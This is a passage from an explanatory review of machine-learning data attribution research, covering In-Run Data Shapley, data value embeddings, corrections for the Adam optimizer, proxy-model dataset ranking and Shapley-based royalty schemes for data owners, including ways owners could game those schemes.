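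Suppose a model trains on the same example twice, with gradient (2, 1) both times and a learning rate of 0.1. The later copy's embedding is (0.2, 0.1). The dot product of the two gradients is 5, so the earlier copy's embedding shrinks to (0.2, 0.1) − 0.1 × 5 × (0.2, 0.1) = (0.1, 0.05). With a validation gradient of (1, 0), the later copy has an influence of 0.2 and the earlier one 0.1. First-order In-Run Data Shapley would give both 0.2 if the validation gradient stayed the same. The earlier copy has less influence because the model would have learned most of the same thing from the later one.

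For a large model, each embedding would have as many entries as the model has parameters, so Wang and colleagues compress the gradients at random to a much shorter length and treat each layer separately. They compared their method with LoGRA, a fast implementation of influence functions, on Pythia-410M and 1% of the Pile. Their method processed about 668 examples per second, compared with 41.6 for LoGRA. This probably overstates their method's speed advantage, since it had already collected its gradients during training. The step after training needed only 0.84 GB of graphics memory, but training needed 64.6 GB, about as much as LoGRA. Both methods used about 170 GB of disk space.

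Wang and colleagues tested accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a network small enough to retrain once for each deleted example. The embeddings' estimates correlated strongly with the true effects, both for removing an example from only the last pass through the data and for removing it from all three. Influence functions correlated very weakly with the true effects and could not distinguish the two cases. However, the researchers trained this network with plain gradient descent, the setting for which they had derived the method.

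### Three phases of influence

On Pythia-410M, the embeddings suggested that influence on the final model goes through three phases. Data from a short period at the very start had a strong influence. Influence was then low for a long stretch before rising steadily until the end of training.

Wang and colleagues attribute the first phase to the large gradients at the start of training. These move the parameters a long way and then shrink quickly, so later steps never fully erase the effect. Data in the middle phase has no such advantage, and similar text that comes later replaces its influence. They distinguish this loss of influence from a model forgetting what it has learned. A passage on quantum computing may lose influence because the model has since trained on ten others, even though the model's knowledge of quantum computing has improved.

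If this account is right, careful data selection should matter most at the beginning and end of training. Wang and colleagues tested this with a separate selection method, which favors examples whose gradients resemble those of validation data. Using it only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as using it throughout. Using it only in the opening phase, less than 4% of training, gave about half of the benefit. It is less clear how much computing is saved by limiting selection to the two periods, because they say in one place that these periods make up less than half of training and in another that the computing required falls more than fivefold.

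### The Adam problem

Both methods assume plain gradient descent, in which an update is the sum of the examples' gradients times the learning rate. Almost everyone trains language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, including Wang and colleagues when they trained GPT-2. Adam averages gradients over recent steps and makes relatively smaller updates to parameters whose gradients have been large.

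Adam's rescaling of gradients can turn a helpful example into a harmful one. If the validation gradient is (1, 1) and an example's gradient is (2, −1), their dot product is 1, so the example helps. But suppose the first parameter has recently had gradients four times as large as the second. Adam then shrinks the first entry of the example's gradient, giving (0.5, −1), and the dot product becomes −0.5. Wang and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch in both papers and argued that the approximation worked well in practice. The data-cleaning result partly supports them, since the scores helped a model trained with AdamW.

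In February 2026, Ding, Zhang and colleagues published a correction in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. They treat Adam's averages from earlier steps as fixed and replace its scaling with a linear approximation, which allows a version of the ghost technique to work again. On GPT-2 Small, training with this method ran at about 95% of normal speed and used almost no extra memory.

Ding and colleagues report three different correlations between the plain-gradient scores and the true contributions under Adam: 0.11 in the abstract, 0.74 in the introduction, and 0.84 in a test within a single training run. How much the correction matters depends on which figure is used. The single-run test is probably the fairest comparison, and the corrected scores reached 0.999 in it. The 0.11 seems to come from comparing two separate runs, one with each optimizer. Ding and colleagues also found a correlation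 of only about 0.06 between retraining-based Shapley values under the two optimizers. The optimizer may not be the main cause, because Wang and Jia had found correlations just as low between repeated runs of the same procedure.

The practical gains were modest. When Ding and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 10% of a set of film-review sentences, a small model classified 88.8% of the validation sentences correctly, compared with 87.0% after random removal. When they removed 30%, the figures were 86.8% and 86.0%. They tested the plain-gradient scores only on models trained without Adam, so this experiment doesn't show how much better the corrected scores are at choosing data for the same model.

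### Accuracy tests in 2026

In May 2026, Deng and colleagues, including Wang, tested data value embedding on models trained with AdamW. They retrained the models without individual examples and compared the true effects with the method's estimates. They also derived a corrected version that follows AdamW's updates. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the retraining results at the highest and lowest learning rates in each setting.

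| Model and data | Original, highest rate | Corrected, highest rate | Original, lowest rate | Corrected, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every setting, and on the two language models it often doubled or nearly doubled the correlation. But at high learning rates the corrected scores can still be poor. Most of the remaining error comes from the Taylor approximation, and this error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps between an example's use and the end of training.

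The scores for the earliest data are probably the least accurate, because the most training steps come after them, and the finding that the first of the three phases is powerful depends on those scores. Averages over whole batches may be more reliable than individual scores, and the selection experiment provides separate support. Still, it would be worth repeating the analysis with the corrected method.

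Deng and colleagues also found that estimating effects further into training does not always lead to better choices of data. They scored candidates by their estimated effect K steps later, where K = 0 amounts to the first-order In-Run score. A small or moderate K did as well as scores computed over the whole run, or better. On MNIST, the best K they tried was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 at 0.0001. In-Run Data Shapley ignores an example's distant effects, but this may therefore do little harm when the aim is to select data.

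A benchmark from October 2026 raises a broader doubt about whether gradient-based methods can find the documents that taught a model a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Sheng-Yu Wang (of Northeastern and MIT) and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught it each one. They checked whether attribution methods ranked those documents at the top. On the function task, most gradient-based methods, including TracIn, found fewer than 35% of them. The best two did well when one document taught each fact but worse when 50 did. Plain keyword search did well throughout, though the functions' unusual names made the documents easy to find this way.

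Some of the decline with repetition is expected. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting any one of them hardly changes the model, so an accurate estimate of the effect is close to zero. But Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the scores. The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. The standard training loss makes this worse because it multiplies a token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the token that states it keeps only 1% of its weight.

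They removed this factor by computing the scores with a different loss, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together these changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a second benchmark, they deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. Changing the loss alone made the resulting drop in factual accuracy up to 4.9 times as large.

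Yu and colleagues did not test either of Wang's methods, but both start from the same kind of gradient, and first-order In-Run Data Shapley is the full version of the TracIn score that did badly in their tests. Wang's methods probably share the weakness, and the same two changes might well fix it.

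## Choosing training data and paying the people who supply it

In-Run Data Shapley scores examples that the model is going to train on anyway. GREATS, which Wang published in 2024 with Tong Wu, Song, Mittal and Jia, makes much the same estimate before the model trains on a batch and uses it to choose the examples. At every step, it scores more candidates than it needs by how much each would lower the validation loss, and greedily picks the best. The choice can therefore change as the model learns, whereas a filter that runs before training can't account for changes in how useful an example is. The drawback is that GREATS spends time scoring examples that it then discards.

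GREATS scores candidates by their raw gradients, so it has the same mismatch with Adam as Wang's attribution methods. Its successor, *OPUS* (Shaobo Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), scores the update the optimizer would make. It also picks partly at random, giving higher-scoring candidates a better chance, to avoid filling a batch with near-duplicates. A version of the ghost technique kept the extra computing to 4.7%. With a large GPT-2 model and ordinary web text, OPUS raised average accuracy on ten benchmarks by 2.2% over random selection and cut the computing needed by a factor of eight. However, it guided the selection with training passages that resembled benchmark material, so part of the gain may come from choosing data similar to the tests.

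### Ranking datasets with small models

Before training a full-size model, a company must decide how strictly to filter web pages, how many duplicates to remove and how much code or science to include. It can't afford to train a full-size model on every option, so its data team trains a small proxy model on each candidate dataset and recommends the dataset whose model performs best. To keep the comparison fair, the team normally uses the same settings for every proxy model, including the learning rate.

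According to *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, this kind of fairness is a mistake. Once the data team has chosen, a second team tunes the large model's settings to suit that dataset. The company therefore wants the dataset D with the smallest value of

min over λ of ℓ(D, λ),

where λ stands for the settings and ℓ for the large model's validation loss. A dataset that does well at one arbitrary setting may not be the one that does best at its own.

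The researchers used DCLM, a popular collection of filtered web text, to show how easily the ranking can flip. They compared it with a variant that removed repetitive documents more strictly. For example, the standard filter drops a document if more than 15% of its characters are in repeated five-word sequences, and the variant lowered that limit to 8%. They trained GPT-2 Small on each dataset at two similar learning rates, both reasonable. DCLM did better on validation loss and on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter variant did better on both at the slightly higher rate.

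A single training step shows how this can happen. The drop in validation loss is roughly

gain = ηa − η²c/2,

where η is the learning rate, a measures how well the dataset's gradient lines up with the validation gradient, and c measures the curvature of the loss in the direction of the step. Let dataset A have a = 1 and c = 20, and dataset B have a = 0.8 and c = 5. At η = 0.01, A gains 0.009 and B gains 0.00775. At η = 0.05, A gains 0.025 and B gains 0.03375. The curvature term grows with the square of the learning rate, so it eventually outweighs A's better alignment.

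The proposed remedy is to train the proxies at a very small learning rate, around 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, where curvature hardly matters. The usual rate for GPT-2 Small is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The resulting models perform poorly, but the data team only needs to know which one performs best.

The one-step formula doesn't justify this remedy. If each dataset used its own best rate, a/c, A would gain 0.025 and B would gain 0.064. B is therefore the better dataset after tuning, but A looks better at a very small rate. One step is a crude model of a training run with thousands of steps, so this hardly refutes the method, but the case for the method has to rest on the theorem and the experiments.

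The theorem concerns random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer stays at its random starting values while only the second layer learns. Take two datasets whose best achievable validation losses differ. The researchers proved that if the network is wide enough and trains for enough steps T, the dataset with the lower expected validation loss is also the one with the lower best achievable loss, provided that

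c₀/T ≤ η ≤ min(αBm, η_max).

Here B is the batch size, m is the network width, and c₀, α and η_max are constants that depend on the two datasets.

The lower limit means that a smaller learning rate needs a longer run, because the proof relies on the network having almost finished fitting its data. A language model training at 10⁻⁶ is presumably far from that point, since the researchers call such rates impractical for full training. The theorem also assumes that each input has exactly one correct output, but in ordinary text the same opening words can continue in many ways. It therefore supports the remedy in a simplified setting but doesn't explain why the remedy works for language models.

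### The test on 23 datasets

The experiments are much stronger evidence. The researchers built 23 datasets: ten mixtures of sources from the Pile, three well-known web collections, six mixtures of higher- and lower-quality web text, and four versions of DCLM with stricter removal of repetition. They used three families of models with between 70 million and 1 billion parameters. For each dataset, they separately searched over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, which discourages large parameters, for the large models. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

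When GPT-2 Small was trained with a very small learning rate, its ranking of the datasets had a Spearman correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a tuned Pythia-1B. The introduction gives this rate as 10⁻⁵ and the caption of the figure it cites gives 10⁻⁶, but both are within the recommended range. With GPT2-Large as the target, the correlations for three proxies were below 0.75 at their standard rates and above 0.92 at rates below 10⁻⁴. A team that used the standard rate and tried only the proxy's top few datasets on the full-size model could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best available.

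Changing the proxy's batch size or weight decay made little difference when the learning rate was small. One proxy ranked the datasets almost as well after 3,000 steps as after its full 11,000, which suggests that teams could stop these runs early. The researchers also summed the alignment between training and validation gradients over the first 2,000 steps, which is close to summing first-order In-Run scores for whole batches. This sum still correlated at about 0.88 with the large model's results at learning rates where the proxy's own loss correlated at less than 0.4. The proxy therefore seems to have had the right information at ordinary learning rates, but its final loss obscured it.

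Among the six quality mixtures, an even split between higher- and lower-quality text did best after tuning, ahead of the mixture with no low-quality text. This result counts against a common way of filtering. The quality labels came from a simple model of Wikipedia's language, but the validation text covered far more than encyclopedia articles.

The largest model in the study has 1 billion parameters, about eight times as many as GPT-2 Small. Frontier models are far larger, and their developers train them further with reinforcement learning, which the study didn't examine. The study also covered only training that uses each passage once. More seriously, the best dataset may change with model size even when every model is tuned perfectly. The study cites a 2025 proof by Xinran Gu and colleagues that the best ratio of factual text to web text can shift considerably between small and large models.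 No choice of learning rate would fix that, and a test that stops at 1 billion parameters could easily miss it.

Wang says in his CV that the study "Impacted Google's data efforts for frontier AI development" and that Google integrated In-Run Data Shapley into the same efforts. Both statements are plausible, since he was working on data for Gemini as a student researcher. But he doesn't name a model or a decision that changed, and Google doesn't appear to have described any.

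### Royalties from Shapley values

Wang has argued in three papers that the people who supply training data should share in the money it earns. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposed a formula for royalties. Wang wrote it with Zhun Deng of Columbia, Hiroaki Chiba-Okabe and Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania, and Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI.

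A streaming service knows which song it played, whereas a generative model draws on its whole training set at once, so somebody has to estimate who contributed. *Computational Copyright* (2023), a parallel proposal for AI-generated music, treats this as the main technical obstacle. Wang and colleagues measure a group of owners S by how much likelier their data makes a given output x:

v(S) = log [p_S(x) / p_∅(x)],

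where p_S is the probability of x under a model that trained on the group's data as well as public-domain material, and p_∅ is the probability under a model that trained on public-domain material alone. They then compute each owner's Shapley value, replace negative values with zero and divide by the total.

Suppose a picture has v = 3 with a photographer's work alone, 1 with a painter's work alone, and 3.5 with both. The photographer's Shapley value is (3 + 2.5)/2 = 2.75 and the painter's is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, so the photographer gets 79% of the royalty and the painter 21%.

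The developer keeps a share of the revenue before the rest goes to the data owners. The paper suggests setting that share by adding the developer to the game as a player without whom nobody can produce anything. With one data owner, each side gets half. With three owners who hold identical data, the developer gets three quarters and each owner gets a twelfth. Owners whose work is easy to replace would therefore receive little, even under a rule designed to be fair to them.

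In the tests, the shares were mostly as expected. The researchers retrained a model on different combinations of owners' data, using works by four painters from a public art collection, four brands' logos and five sources of text. For pictures in one painter's style, that painter received the largest share. For a medical abstract, the collection of medical abstracts received the largest share, followed by full medical papers, while a collection of European Parliament proceedings had a negative value.

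In the logo test, when the model drew a Coca-Cola or DHL logo, which none of the four brands had supplied, the shares came out nearly equal. The paper treats this as a sign of fairness. But the shares always add up to 100%, so each brand would collect about a quarter of the royalty for a picture their data had barely influenced. On a set of algebra problems, Wikipedia was the only source with a clearly positive value, so it would presumably have received nearly all the money. Dividing by the total discards information about how much the owners contributed overall, so a workable scheme would probably need to pay less when the total is small.

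Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the authors expect the scheme to work best with a handful of large owners, and suggest that developers could compute shares for a sample of outputs and apply the averages to all their revenue. They mention In-Run Data Shapley as a way to avoid retraining.

### What data deals pay for now

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for NeurIPS 2025, examines existing deals for AI training data. Jia and Luis Oala, of the company Brickroad, led the paper, with Wang, Song, and Wenjie Xiong, Suqin Ge and Feiyang Kang of Virginia Tech. They collected 73 publicly known deals. Only six mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those has a public figure, of $2,500. Another 15 deals, without revenue sharing, have public figures that total $677.3 million.

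They conclude from this that creators' royalties round to zero. That is true of the disclosed money, but 57 of the 73 deals disclose no amount, including five of the six that share revenue. News accounts for 26 of the deals, and newspapers usually pay their reporters salaries, so a deal without royalties doesn't mean the writers went unpaid. The case is clearer for platforms such as Reddit. According to the authors, Reddit had made $203 million from licences by early 2024 and passed none of it to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

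Jia and colleagues blame three faults that make each other worse. Records of who made the data get lost, individuals have little bargaining power against platforms and AI companies, and buyers pay lump sums that don't reflect what the data later turns out to be worth. Their proposed exchange, EDVEX, would test samples of data on small models to predict which combinations help with a buyer's task. The owners of a useful combination would form a temporary union and sell it together, at auction or at a price based on the predicted improvement. Software would track where each owner's data went, and a rule such as the Shapley value would divide the proceeds.

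Much of the proposed exchange depends on Wang's other research. Its small-scale tests are proxy runs, so running them all at one ordinary learning rate could price datasets in the wrong order. The authors have not built or piloted the exchange, and they list several problems they can't yet solve, including sellers who tailor their data to the scoring method and a price collapse for data that many people can supply.

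### From influence to payment

In an early version of the In-Run Data Shapley paper, Wang and colleagues offered an experiment as evidence that data owners deserve payment even when a model's output looks nothing like their work. They took a training passage from Wikipedia about a musician and had GPT-4 write new texts that were less and less similar to it. The least similar was a short story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. They then checked how high the original passage ranked, among about 320,000 training passages, as a contributor to each new text. BM25, in the last column, only compares words.

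| New text | In-Run Data Shapley (second-order) | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Same topic only | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

An average rank of about 142 puts the passage in the top 0.05%, although it shared almost no wording with the new text. This is decent evidence that the scores detect more than copied words. It is a weaker argument for royalties, because the passage could rank 142nd and still account for a negligible part of the result. The experiment also started from a single passage.

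Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but leaves facts, ideas and topics free for anyone to use. A story about a violinist that takes no wording, plot or characters from the Wikipedia passage would be unlikely to infringe its copyright, however high the passage ranks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that disputes usually concern near-verbatim copying, but want the debate to cover influence as well.

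AI companies copy works to train on them, but influence scores can't determine whether they need permission to do so. In the United States, that depends largely on the fair use doctrine. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) describe US law on this question as far from settled. They also report that German courts have ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics but in favour of LAION, a group that compiles datasets, in a case about web scraping.

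A good reply to this is that the royalty proposal describes a contract, so owners and developers can agree to pay for influence whether or not the law requires it. But they might not want to. Wührl and colleagues point out that payment could instead depend on similarity between the output and a work, or on any use of the work in training. Texts with causal influence on an output can look unrelated to it, which may be hard to explain to the people whose payments depend on that influence. The deal they discuss most closely, between Danish news publishers and the AI company ProRata, relies on a system that looks up articles while answering, so it doesn't need influence estimates. Wührl and colleagues also doubt that better valuation would help owners much while AI companies can go without licences.

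Even willing parties would have to deal with cheating. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a "shell company attack", in which one owner splits up its data and enters each part as a separate owner. In the paper's illustration, two owners have 100 examples each, drawn from two easily separated classes, and the second owner divides its examples among up to four companies. Suppose any one participant's data is enough to train an accurate model. Each owner then has a Shapley value of one half. If the second owner splits into four companies, there are five equal participants, and the second owner collects four fifths of the money for the same 100 examples.

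One defence is to compute a value for every example and pay each owner the sum, so that moving examples between companies doesn't change the total payment. In-Run Data Shapley already scores examples individually. But scores for single examples can be very noisy, as Wang and Jia found with retraining-based Data Shapley. The royalty proposal used large blocks of data partly to avoid that noise. Adding up many scores should cancel some of it, though nobody seems to have tested how much in a scheme that pays real money.

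Valuing examples individually doesn't stop an owner from submitting the same data twice. If the second owner in the illustration duplicated all 100 examples, its share would rise from a half to two thirds. First-order In-Run Data Shapley is especially vulnerable to this because it gives every copy a full score. Removing duplicates first would catch exact copies, but the paraphrase experiment suggests that a reworded copy could keep much of the original's influence. An owner could cheaply reword a whole archive with a language model.

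Wang and colleagues admit that data owners could game their formula by splitting or copying data, and leave a solution to later work. Wührl and colleagues suggest crediting the oldest of several matching sources. This would remove the reward for making copies, but it would require reliable dates and a way to recognise a rewritten text as a copy.
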